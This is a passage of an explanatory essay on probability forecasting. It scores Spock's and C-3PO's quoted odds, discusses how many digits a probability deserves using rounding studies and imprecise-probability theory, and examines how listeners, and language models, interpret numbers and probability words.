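Suppose the forecaster in the example had been wrong more systematically, and two of his 90% events and seven of his 20% events had happened. His resolution would still be 0.0625, because his forecasts would still separate the more likely events from the less likely ones, but in the wrong order. Reliability would rise to 0.37 and the Brier score to 0.555.

Galef found a similar pattern in Spock's record. Jackson reports in *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality* that she searched all the transcripts of *Star Trek* episodes and films she could find for words such as "odds", "probability", "chance", "definitely" and "probably". She then noted each of Spock's predictions that turned out true or false. Events he called impossible happened 83% of the time. More generally, the more confident he was that something would happen, the less likely it was to happen.

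Jackson doesn't say how many "impossible" events there were. The 83% could come from five cases out of six, so it may be less reliable than it sounds. The word search also misses any prediction that Spock makes without one of the words, and someone has to choose a number for words like "unlikely", as they do for K-2SO's "very high".

*Comparing Spock's predictions to a coin flip*, a small file by g-leech on the code-sharing site GitHub, makes those decisions explicit. It lists 24 of Spock's predictions, with "impossible" entered as 0%, "likely" as 75% and near-certainty as 99.5%.

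| Probability assigned | Predictions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0% ("impossible") | 8 | 7 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% to 82.5% | 6 | 4 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 1 |

Seven out of eight is 87.5%, which differs slightly from Galef's figure, but the extremes are the wrong way round here too. The Brier score is 0.57. Flipping a coin to declare each event certain or impossible would average 0.50, and saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Murphy's formula gives a reliability of 0.43, a resolution of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.24. The resolution is probably too generous, because three of the probabilities appear only once, and the outcome rate for a single prediction is always 0% or 100%. Still, the score is bad almost entirely because of poor calibration, and a captain who had noticed the pattern could have made good use of Spock's predictions by treating "impossible" as "quite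 likely".

Spock's logarithmic loss is infinite, because seven events happened that he had given no chance. That may be too harsh, since people often say "impossible" when they mean something like one in a thousand. At that probability, his loss on each of the seven would be 6.9, and his Brier score would barely change.

Galef mainly criticizes Spock for not learning. He has worked with non-Vulcans for years and has had many chances to see that they don't behave as he thinks they should, but in her account he blames the world for not behaving properly. Galef says that most people can become very well calibrated within a single subject, such as trivia, after a couple of hours of practice, though the skill carries over only partly to other subjects.

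### C-3PO's record

C-3PO's numerical record is much shorter. Nerdist's *The Odds Say C-3PO Was Always Making up His Math* counts three occasions in the nine main films on which he quotes specific odds. The first odds are R2-D2's estimate of the chances of surviving a night on the ice planet, which Nerdist gives as 725 to 1 but the script gives as 775 to 1. The second are for the asteroid field. The third, in *The Last Jedi*, are 15,428 to 1 for finding another way out of an old rebel base. The heroes beat the odds all three times.

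Nerdist multiplies the three figures to get odds of about 41.6 billion to 1 and concludes that C-3PO was making his numbers up. Strictly, it should have multiplied the probabilities, 1/726, 1/3,721 and 1/15,429, which gives about 1 in 41.7 billion. The total log loss is the natural logarithm of 41.7 billion, about 24.5, compared with 2.1 for someone who said 50% each time. If these three were a fair sample of his forecasts, the evidence against him would be overwhelming, even with so few. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the events are independent. A common cause, such as unusually gifted companions, might make the three successes less improbable together, but C-3PO should have allowed for that too.

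Nerdist also mentions statements he makes without numbers, such as "We're doomed!" and "We'll be destroyed for sure!" Taken literally, these are forecasts of 100%, and each one that fails has an infinite log loss. It's fairer to treat them as expressions of fear and leave them out of the score.

### Predictions that never reach the screen

All of these tallies count only what the audience sees. During the *Enterprise*'s voyage, there must have been many days when Spock said a plan would fail, the captain dropped it and nothing happened that would make an episode. If the writers leave out the predictions that come true in a dull way, a good forecaster can look terrible. Sempere (2021), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, goes further and suggests that viewers may be watching a less and less probable series of events, in which Kirk keeps trying something improbable and surviving.

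Suppose Spock says "1%" before 1,000 different escape attempts and is perfectly calibrated, so ten attempts succeed and 990 fail. A writer looking for good stories films nine of the successes and one of the failures. The audience sees ten forecasts of 1% and nine successful escapes. Spock's Brier score is 0.0099 over the full record, which is as good as anyone can do without knowing more about each attempt, but 0.88 over the ten attempts shown on television.

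The odds of success in the filmed record equal the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely the writer is to film a success than a failure. He filmed 90% of the successes and about 0.1% of the failures, a ratio of 891, which turns true odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 1 in favour.

The same process can produce the backwards pattern that Galef found. If Spock is also calibrated when he says "99%", ten in every 1,000 of those forecasts will fail, and a writer who likes surprises might film nine of the failures and one success. Viewers would then see his 99% events happen 10% of the time. His 50% forecasts would look normal, since neither outcome is a surprise. The 24 predictions on GitHub fit this rather well: the extreme forecasts show the backwards pattern, while four of the six between 75% and 82.5% came true, which is about as many as expected. With so few cases, though, the data would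 fit just as well if Spock were overconfident at the extremes.

Predicting something almost certain should earn a forecaster almost no credit. Someone who correctly predicts 365 sunrises and wrongly predicts an asteroid strike has been right 99.7% of the time, but he is still a bad forecaster. Spock's record likewise shouldn't be padded with easy successes, because a crew needs him to be right when the ship is in danger. But this doesn't mean that only the predictions on screen matter. In the example, all 1,000 escapes are equally dangerous, and the writer chose which ones to film after seeing how each turned out. If he had filmed every tenth escape, the audience would have a fair sample.

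The defence has two weak points. Selection cannot make an impossible event appear on screen, so Spock's "impossible" predictions are mistakes unless he was using the word loosely. And a failed escape that killed the crew would have ended the series, so the 990 failures must either have been harmless or have happened to other ships. This second problem is severe for C-3PO, because the films follow the same small group through all three of his predictions. If his odds were right, we would expect only about one in 42 billion such groups to beat all three, and the films would have to follow that one.

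### Writers who choose the outcome

Spock made no predictions beyond those filmed. Writers make up the odds and the escape together, and they usually make the odds long so that the escape will impress. A post at the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *How rational was Spock?*, quotes Galef's findings and then asks where the demand for "dramatic irrationality" is highest. Galef also calls Spock a straw man, set up to make mistakes so that logic and reason will look less impressive than they are. Whether the aim was drama or discrediting logic, the tally of his predictions reflects what the writers wanted from a logical character, and it would be much the same however good his methods were supposed to be.

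Sempere adds that Spock, as Kirk's straight-faced foil, can't consider that he might be in a story. Perhaps Kirk can, which would explain why his implied probabilities do better. Spock could still improve without knowing about the writers, by counting how often the things he called impossible had happened and adjusting his numbers to fit. Sempere is surprised that someone so rational never does this.

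Whether that criticism is fair depends on what Spock remembers. He also lived through the days that weren't broadcast, so he has seen more than the audience has. If he remembers 990 failed escapes for every ten that worked, he is right to keep saying 1%. But he should have changed his estimates before the end of the first season if most of his experience was broadcast.

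## Error bars and the number of digits a probability deserves

Even if Spock learned from his record and corrected his estimates, he would still have to decide how many digits to quote. Science teachers say that a measurement's significant digits are the ones the instrument and method can support, and that a product of several measurements should have no more significant digits than the one with the fewest. This is because arithmetic can't add accuracy to its inputs, as Scholars Online explains in its case against Spock. Multiplying several approximate numbers usually gives an answer more uncertain than any of them.

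The convention is ambiguous when a whole number ends in zero. C-3PO's 3,720 could have three significant digits or four, because the last zero might be a real digit or only a placeholder. According to a possibly apocryphal story, the surveyors who first calculated the height of Mount Everest got exactly 29,000 feet but published 29,002 so that nobody would mistake the figure for a rounded estimate.

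### Multiplying five guesses

The episode doesn't explain how Spock reached 7,824.7, but a natural way to estimate the odds of a raid is to multiply the chances of its steps. Suppose he gives himself and Kirk a 15% chance of passing the sentries, 20% of reaching the commander, 25% of overpowering the guards, 12% of leaving the building and 14% of hiding until their ship returns. The product is 0.000126, or odds of 7,935.5 to 1 against. These five rough guesses produce a figure with as many digits as Spock's. Lowering the guess for the guards from 25% to 20% would change the odds to 9,919.6 to 1.

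Now suppose that each of the five guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and that the errors are independent. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The error in the logarithm of the product is therefore √5 × ln 2, or 1.55, which corresponds to a factor of about 4.7. If each guess is within a factor of 2 of the truth about two times in three, the product is within a factor of 4.7 about as often. Spock's "7,824.7" then stands for a range of roughly 1,700 to 37,000. With inputs this rough, he couldn't justify even "about 8000 to one", as Scholars Online suspects.

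That range assumes that some guesses are too high and others too low. If Spock overrates the Klingons at every step, the errors are all in the same direction. In the worst case they multiply to a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and the range widens to about 245 to 250,000.

### The interval around 3,720 to 1

C-3PO is in a better position if he has records. Will Kurt, writing in Significance, takes the droid's "approximately" as a sign that the data support only a range of success rates. For Kurt's imaginary database of 2 survivors and 7,440 deaths, the Beta curve has an average of 1 in 3,721, but its middle 95% runs from about 1 in 30,700 to 1 in 1,340.

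The ends of that range differ by a factor of 23, although the database contains more than 7,000 flights. The relative error for a rare outcome depends mainly on how many times the outcome has happened. It is about one divided by the square root of that count, or about 70% for two survivors. With 200 survivors and 744,000 deaths, the average would be the same, but the range would narrow to between 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 3,250. C-3PO would need about 2.2 million survivors, and therefore more than 8 billion flights, to justify quoting 3,720 to the nearest ten.

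### Whether one event's probability can have error bars

The interval describes a success rate over many flights, but Solo is about to make only one. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) names John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that a unique event can have a probability. It also gives the usual reply that every event is unique in some way, and that uniqueness depends on the choice of reference class.

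People who defend probabilities without frequencies also have a practical argument. Almost anyone watching the film can see that Solo's chance is above one in a trillion and below 99%, so the only remaining question is where in that range it falls. A speaker who refuses to give a number still has a belief about the chance, and has to describe it with words like "fairly unlikely" and then explain how unlikely that is. On this view, the 50% for a coin toss seems more objective only because everyone watching has the same information about the coin.

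There seems little sense in stating a probability to the nearest percentage point if the next piece of evidence is likely to move it by ten. This is a better objection to a figure like 23% than the critics' complaint that listeners can't see which past cases the forecaster chose or ignored. That complaint is a good reason to ask for the working, but it applies just as much to "fairly unlikely".

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the strongest case for an exact number. He treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. These prices must be consistent with each other. Someone who would pay 0.6 for a ticket on the Falcon's survival and 0.6 for one on its destruction will lose 0.2 by buying both, whatever happens. De Finetti thought the asteroid field had no true probability for a person's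 number to differ from, so error bars would have nothing to measure. Someone who is unsure of the chance averages the possible values. If Leia thinks Solo's chance is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, her fair price is 0.20, the same as if she were certain of 20%.

In his 1991 defence of imprecise probabilities, the statistician Peter Walley dropped de Finetti's requirement that the buying and selling prices of a bet be equal. A passenger who knows nothing about asteroid fields might refuse to pay more than 0.05 for a ticket that pays 1 if he survives, and refuse to sell one for less than 0.60. De Finetti would make him buy and sell at one price, although nothing he knows favours that price over nearby prices. The width of Walley's range also shows how much evidence there is. In one version of his model for counts, *s* successes in *n* trials give a range from *s*/(*n* + 2) to (*s* + 2)/(*n*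 + 2). With no trials, the range is 0 to 100%. With C-3PO's 2 survivors in 7,442 flights, it is 1 in 3,722 to 1 in 1,861.

The philosopher Adam Elga has objected that ranges can lead people to turn down free money. Suppose the passenger's range for survival is 10% to 80%. One bet wins him 15 credits if the ship survives and loses him 10 if it doesn't. Another wins him 15 if the ship doesn't survive and loses him 10 if it does. Together they guarantee him 5 credits. But the first is a bad bet at 10% and the second is a bad bet at 80%, so if he is offered them one at a time and accepts only bets that look good across his whole range, he refuses both. A defender of ranges can answer that the passenger should judge the bets together if he knows that both are coming. Deciding where the range should end is harder, because someone who can't choose between probabilities of 20% and 21% will have just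 as much trouble choosing between lower limits of 10% and 11%.

A forecaster can also keep the exact number and say separately how firm it is. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this idea in the 1970s under the name "resilience". The EA Forum reference entry *Credal resilience* calls a probability more resilient the less we would expect it to change with new evidence. Leia's two ways of reaching 20% differ in resilience. If she is certain of 20%, seeing Solo survive leaves her at 20% for his next asteroid field. If she is torn between 10% and 30%, his survival makes the 30% three times as credible as the 10%, and her probability for the next field rises to 25%.

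The same test distinguishes between two databases C-3PO might have. If he has 2 survivors on record, one more would change his estimate from 1 in 3,721 to 1 in 2,481. If he has 200, one more would change it only to 1 in 3,702.

A forecaster could therefore say "20%, but a day's research would probably change my estimate by ten points". She can't say in which direction, because if she expected the estimate to rise, she should raise it now. But anyone can check the size of the change by looking at her estimate after the day's research. She has to specify the evidence, since an estimate that wouldn't change after another hour's thought might change after a conversation with an expert.

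Resilience matters most to someone who can still look for evidence. Fighters are chasing Solo, so he needs only the number, but Kirk might put off the raid if he knew an hour's scouting could change the odds tenfold. Walley's ranges are most useful to someone who would rather decline a bet than make up a price. For most other purposes, an exact number with a note on its resilience seems best, because it can be scored and the listener still learns how easily it could change.

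The number of digits in a probability is a poor substitute for a stated error range. "10%" can mean exactly one in ten or anything from 5 to 15%. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) found that US forecasters clearly rounded their probabilities of an economic decline, but found little evidence that they rounded their inflation and unemployment forecasts more when they were less certain. A reader who took a round inflation or unemployment figure as a sign of doubt would therefore often have been wrong.

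### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Experiments can partly answer whether fine distinctions between probabilities mean anything. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) quote him in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and use forecasts from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project to test whether such distinctions are meaningful.

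The data cover 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the percentage scale into bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. With three bins, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

The bins were chosen to match the way analysts write. A two-bin scale represents phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. A three-bin scale represents low, moderate and high confidence, and a seven-bin scale represents the set of phrases that US intelligence agencies use. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on average across questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

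| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| 3 bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| 7 official bins | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The official bins reduced accuracy less on average than seven equal ones because they are narrow at the ends of the scale. *Returns to Precision*, Mellers's slides on the same data, lists "almost no chance" as 1 to 5% and "unlikely" as 20 to 45%.

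The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so low. If they say 2% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins, raises the score to 0.0051, which is nearly thirteen times as high but less than 0.005 more. A few questions like that can dominate an average of percentage losses, so the medians are a better guide.

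Rounding forecasts into seven equal bins raised the superforecasters' error scores by an average of 85.8% in the two end bins, but by only 1.8% around 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding slightly improved the median score in the end bins, presumably because many ordinary forecasters were overconfident there and rounding made their forecasts more cautious.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each forecaster could use, by finding the smallest number at which the median loss was no longer statistically significant. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide, which is finer than seven phrases but much coarser than whole percentages. A one-hour training session and working in a team both increased the number of usable bins. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. People who answered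 more questions could also use more bins, though the researchers note that a longer record makes small losses easier to detect.

Everyone in the study gave percentages, so it did not test what happens when people choose words from the start, and the forecasts extended only 76 days ahead on average. Its results still answer Lowenthal's objection, because a forecaster's greater conviction did contain information about what would happen.

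The evidence on superforecasters doesn't show that one-point steps are meaningful, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Mellers and a larger team rounded forecasts to the nearest 5, 10 and 33 points in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). Rounding to 10 points made superforecasters significantly less accurate, but the team reported no such loss at 5 points. Two comparison groups lost accuracy only at 33 points. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five, so most people weren't attempting anything finer.

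Rounding a probability may lose information even when the loss is too small to detect. A forecaster who hesitates between 10% and 15%, and leans towards 10%, might write 12%. She probably can't tell 12% events from 13% events, but rounding to 10% removes any sign that she hesitated. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary forecaster called Overprecise Omar, who uses more numbers than he can tell apart. A commenter on the post points out that if the events Omar rates at 25% happen more often than those he rates at 5%, the events he rates at 15% must differ in frequency from at least one of those groups, even if nobody has enough data to say which.

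### What rounding costs

The size of the loss is easy to calculate. Stating a probability that is off by *e* adds *e*² to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest multiple of *d* produces errors between −*d*/2 and *d*/2, and if all errors in that range are equally common, the average of *e*² is

(1/*d*) × ∫ *e*² d*e*, taken from −*d*/2 to *d*/2, which equals *d*²/12.

Rounding to ten-point steps adds about 0.0008 to the Brier score, and rounding to one-point steps adds 0.000008. The increase is the same for a forecaster whose numbers are noisy, as long as her rounding errors are unrelated to her other errors, so keeping her last digit still improves her score slightly.

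The formula agrees fairly well with the tournament data. For three bins it predicts an increase of 0.009, or 6% of the forecasters' average score of 0.153, and the median loss in the data was 7.3%. For two bins it predicts 14%, but the median was 22.1%, probably because so many forecasts were near 0% or 100%, where moving to the middle of a wide bin changes them most.

Most forecasting contests are too noisy to detect losses this small. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, scored twelve language models on a few hundred questions about future events. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 with a standard error of about 0.01. That standard error is about twelve times the loss from rounding to ten-point steps.

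Scoring the same forecasts before and after rounding removes much of this noise, because the questions are identical, but the change in score still varies from question to question. For a well-calibrated forecaster with a score like o3's, the standard deviation of the change from ten-point rounding is about 0.021, or 25 times the average change. The forecaster would need about 2,600 questions before the average loss exceeded two standard errors, about 10,000 for five-point rounding, and about 260,000 for one-point rounding. So it isn't surprising that the 2015 study found no loss at five points. It could detect the loss at ten because it had many forecasters on each question, and their rounding errors partly cancelled.

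### Rounding near 0 and 100%

The Brier score charges the same for a given rounding error anywhere on the scale. The logarithmic score doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is off by a small amount *e*, the expected extra log loss is about

*e*² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

If the true probability is *p*, a forecast that is off by a small error *e* adds about *e*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) to the expected log loss. This is 2*e*² when *p* is 50% and about 50*e*² when *p* is 1%, so the same error adds 25 times as much at 1%. Rounding 50.4% to 50% adds about 0.00003, while rounding 0.6% to 1% adds about 0.0009. Rounding 0.4% to zero is far worse, since the penalty is infinite if the event happens. When Friedman and colleagues tried the logarithmic score, 19% of their forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%, so they changed these to 1% and 99%.

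Counting decimal places in a percentage is misleading near 0% or 100%. An increase from 50% to 54.9% barely changes the odds, which go from even to about 1.2 to 1. An increase from 95% to 99.9% is the same number of points but takes the odds from 19 to 1 to 999 to 1. For long odds, counting the significant digits of the odds themselves makes more sense. C-3PO could have used one significant digit, "about 4,000 to 1", and added less than a millionth to his expected log loss, even if 3,720 to 1 were exactly right.

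### How long a record each digit needs

A digit can be worth stating even if nobody could ever check it, but a forecaster who claims to be accurate to a certain digit needs a long record to prove it. Suppose she makes *n* forecasts at the same probability, and we want to tell whether the events really happen at a rate *p* or at one that differs from it by δ. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference to equal two standard errors, *n* must be

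4*p*(1 − *p*)/δ².

Kurt's calculation gave Solo a 73% chance. Telling 73% from 70% takes about 930 forecasts, and telling 73.4% from 73% takes about 49,000. These are minimum figures, because even with that many forecasts, the forecaster would miss a real difference of that size about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly twice as many.

The table compares the cost of rounding with the record needed to tell a 70% forecast from the next step up.

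| Step | Brier cost of rounding, per forecast | Forecasts needed at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.0008 | 84 |
| 5 points | 0.0002 | 336 |
| 1 point | 0.000008 | 8,400 |
| 0.1 point | 0.00000008 | 840,000 |

With steps ten times finer, rounding adds a hundredth as much to the Brier score per forecast, but confirming that the finer steps are real takes 100 times as many forecasts. The total over those forecasts is therefore the same in every row, about 0.07 Brier points, which is less than the 0.09 that a single 70% forecast adds when it comes true.

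Some probabilities don't need a record of past outcomes to justify their digits, because they come from a known mechanism. The 2.7027% chance of hitting a number in roulette is one example. Spock has no such mechanism for his odds of escape. To tell his 7,824.7 to 1 from Kirk's 7,824 to 1, someone would have to watch about 4 trillion attempts, of which some 500 million would succeed. At one attempt per second, that would take about 124,000 years.

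## Stating a probability so that the listener is not misled

Kirk could not check the last digit of Spock's odds, so he had to judge how much Spock knew from how he stated them. Most people who hear a probability are in the same position, and they rely on assumptions that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. We expect speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear, to have evidence for what they say, and to give as much detail as the occasion needs but no more. Grice used the term conversational implicature for what a speaker conveys through these expectations, beyond the literal meaning of the words.

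### Why an exact number implies exact knowledge

Suppose a mechanic says that a repair will take 43 minutes. "About three quarters of an hour" would have been just as useful, so the customer assumes the mechanic had a reason to be more exact. The customer probably concludes that the mechanic has timed the job before, even though he never said so.

A listener can infer less about what the speaker knows from a round number than from a precise one, because the speaker may not know the exact value or may think it doesn't matter. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of research on how people and language models express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note that a speaker can usually say "50" when the value is 52 without complaint, but saying "52" when it is 50 can seem misleading.

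Kirk's exchange with Spock depends on this inference. Kirk drops the .7 when he repeats the odds, as most listeners would with a detail they can't use. By restoring it, Spock implies that it matters and that he has grounds for it. He could take that back when Kirk remarks on how close the approximation is, but he doesn't.

If the exchange is banter, as the critic at Doux Reviews thinks, Spock isn't misleading anyone. Grice observed that a speaker can break a rule of conversation so openly that the listener looks for another meaning, and quoting the odds of a nearly hopeless raid to a decimal place may just be Spock's way of showing that he is calm. That works because Kirk knows him well, but a stranger might have taken the number literally.

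### Experiments on round and sharp numbers

Psychologists have found that people make the same inference outside fiction. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012), Zhang and Schwarz gave people the same quantity in coarse or fine units. People treated the version in finer units as more exact, but the effect disappeared when they had reason to doubt that the speaker was following Grice's rules of conversation. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer reported in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people take a precise estimate as a sign of confidence and prefer advice from whoever gives it.

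Listeners also reward precise estimates that are wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed people pairs of estimates and the true value. Most preferred a narrow range that just missed the truth to a very wide one that contained it. Yaniv and Foster argue that people weigh accuracy against informativeness, since a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to use. A forecaster who wants people to listen therefore has a reason to sound more exact than her evidence justifies.

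It is less clear whether listeners also take round numbers as rough. The linguist Manfred Krifka has argued that they do, because a round number is easier to say and often all a speaker needs. Katzir and Ariel tested this in four experiments with American English speakers in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* (2026). Some participants saw round numbers between 20 and 90, and others saw the same numbers plus two.

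In the first experiment, 420 people read a sentence such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", learned the actual number, and judged whether the sentence was a reasonable description. When the actual number was 3 or 7 away, they accepted round numbers more often than sharp ones, so people know that speakers round. When it was 14 away, there was no credible difference.

The next two experiments tested what participants thought the speaker had meant. Participants saw a statement beginning "According to what John said" and accepted or rejected it. The table gives the share who accepted a looser version, with round and sharp numbers combined.

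| John's words | Accepted "27–33 marbles" (236 people) | Accepted "close to 30 marbles" (234 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly 30" | 6% | 21% |
| "30" | 10% | 37% |
| "about 30" | 86% | 87% |

People treated a plain "30" much more like "exactly 30" than like "about 30". In the first of these two experiments, they were very slightly more willing to accept a range for round numbers than for sharp ones, but the difference was too small to be credible and didn't reappear in the second. In the last experiment, another 420 people judged whether the speaker was right. Only 15% said yes when the number was off by 3, although a closer analysis of those cases found that people were slightly more tolerant of round numbers when the true count was lower.

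These results conflict with earlier work. Katzir and Ariel cite a 2022 study by Beltrama and Schwarz in which 35 to 45% of participants, depending on what sort of person the speaker seemed to be, accepted a round figure such as 200 when the true value was 207.06. Katzir and Ariel suggest that people may tolerate rounding more in measurements, which Beltrama and Schwarz used, than in counts of objects. Katzir and Ariel's own sentences also had no context to show whether precision mattered. Neither study tested probabilities, which are estimates and may be closer to measurements than to counts.

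A speaker who rounds a number to show doubt can't be sure that anyone will notice. Adding "about" is safer, and C-3PO does say "approximately", but Solo can't tell from that word how large the error might be. If he judges by the digits that follow, he may well think 3,720 is accurate to the nearest ten.

### Words, percentages, ranges and counts

With a word such as "unlikely", speakers can answer quickly and avoid claiming more knowledge than they have, but listeners have to supply a number themselves. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, "possible" could mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are serious. For example, "possible" deafness sounded more likely than "possible" insomnia even though the two conditions were equally common. People also hedge out of politeness,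 especially to someone of higher rank, so a captain can't always tell whether an officer's "perhaps" expresses doubt or tact. Speakers still tend to prefer words, while listeners tend to prefer numbers. In medicine and intelligence work, where a misunderstanding can be disastrous, speakers tend to prefer numbers too.

If the speaker gives a round percentage, the listener no longer has to guess what number the speaker has in mind, and rounding makes most forecasts only slightly less accurate. But the listener may take "30%" as exact, and "50%" may mean either an even chance or that the speaker has no idea. Round percentages also don't work for very long odds, which both Spock and C-3PO would have to round to 0%.

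An exact percentage is appropriate for a roulette wheel, or for a forecaster whose numbers go straight into a calculation. In conversation, it implies evidence that the speaker may not have. Ulmer and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk with machines, and that listeners who struggle with numbers may misread the figures anyway.

A range makes the uncertainty explicit, but "10 to 30%" is ambiguous. It could mean the forecaster's lowest and highest guesses, or the range she expects her estimate to stay in after another day's research, so she should say which. She may also be tempted to narrow it, because listeners often prefer narrower estimates, as Yaniv and Foster found. The temptation is weaker if she will be advising the same people again. Ulmer and colleagues report that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust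 in speakers who hedged holds up better.

Lohr's "3 in every 10,000 previous crews" gives a frequency and its source, so Solo can object that those crews had worse pilots or slower ships. Counts are also easy to compare if they use the same total. "13 in 10,000" for Luke's night in the snow and "3 in 10,000" for the asteroid field are easier to rank than "one in 776" and "one in 3,721". But if C-3PO is guessing, Lohr's wording misleads Solo more than "3,720 to 1" does, because it refers to crews that may never have existed.

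For most decisions, it is probably best to give a round number with "about" and a few words on where it comes from. A word such as "likely" is enough on its own when any probability it could reasonably mean would lead to the same decision.

### How language models translate probability words

When a language model writes "unlikely", its user has to guess a number, as Kirk would, and that guess may differ from the number the model assigns to the word. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability, repeating each expression ten times per model. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

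The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and gave numbers close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People disagree about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50.

Petridis and colleagues point out that a reader will therefore tend to underestimate the probability behind a model's hedge. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may be more reassured than the model's number justifies. The gap seemed about 2 percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

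This warning assumes that a model uses a word in the same sense when writing it as when asked what it means. To check, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. But four models, mostly small ones, were off by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the 25 points they would have been off by if they had always answered 50. A user can't safely translate a hedge from models like these into any number.

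Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent, though not closer to people's. It also produced some strange errors, such as one trial in which gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely the question's text was to occur in ordinary writing. The tests also presented the probability words on their own, outside any sentence. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others showing that models give the same word a higher number when it describes a statement they rate as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people.

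### How people react to a model's confidence

Grice assumes that speakers choose their words to suit what they know. Ulmer and colleagues note that people tend to see language models as human, although they can assess only the response, not the reasoning or intention behind it. A user may therefore assume that the model had a reason for writing 87% instead of "about 90%", whether or not it did.

Research by Steyvers and others (2025), cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that users overestimate how accurate models' answers are, and that longer explanations make users more confident even when the answers are no better. The gap between users' confidence and the models' accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence. This suggests that hedging can help, but the finding concerns the wording of explanations, and a bare percentage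 might affect readers differently.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells the company's models to express uncertainty in ordinary language, with phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". They should avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly asks for them. For quantities they are unsure of, they should use round numbers with words like "about", or a range where appropriate. In one example, the question is how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is a violation.

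In a less consistent example, a model asked for the population of Paraguay searches the web and answers "approximately 6,972,807", which OpenAI marks as compliant. OpenAI marks 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as a violation because that figure is probably out of date. The approved answer names its source, but it has the same fault as Spock's "approximately 7,824.7". The two figures differ by about 14%, far more than the population could have grown since the census, so even the second digit is in doubt. "Between 6 and 7 million" would have been a better answer.

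OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, so this wording may have changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed some outdated guidance. The summary doesn't mention percentages or rounding, but it refers to a few other small changes.

In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and to avoid creating false impressions, including through "misleading implicature". The list of honesty principles contains no rule about percentages or digits, but an unsupported decimal would seem to break these principles even if the number happened to be right. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a failure of honesty.

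OpenAI's default of using words is sensible for everyday questions, where a percentage would often be falsely precise. But users are likely to read those words as lower probabilities than the model would assign. Someone with a serious decision to make should ask for a number and what it is based on.

### Better lines for C-3PO and Spock

A commander needs to compare his options, and neither C-3PO nor Spock helps with that. If Solo is certain to be caught in open space, a chance of 3 in 10,000 among the asteroids may still be the best he has. If he could surrender and live, it is a terrible risk. He also has only a few seconds to listen, so the most important point should come first. Assuming that C-3PO really has the records, he could say:

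"Hardly any ship survives this, sir. It's about 3 in 10,000 on record, mostly with worse pilots. Surrender may be safer."

Without records, he should leave out the number and say that he expects the rocks to destroy them.

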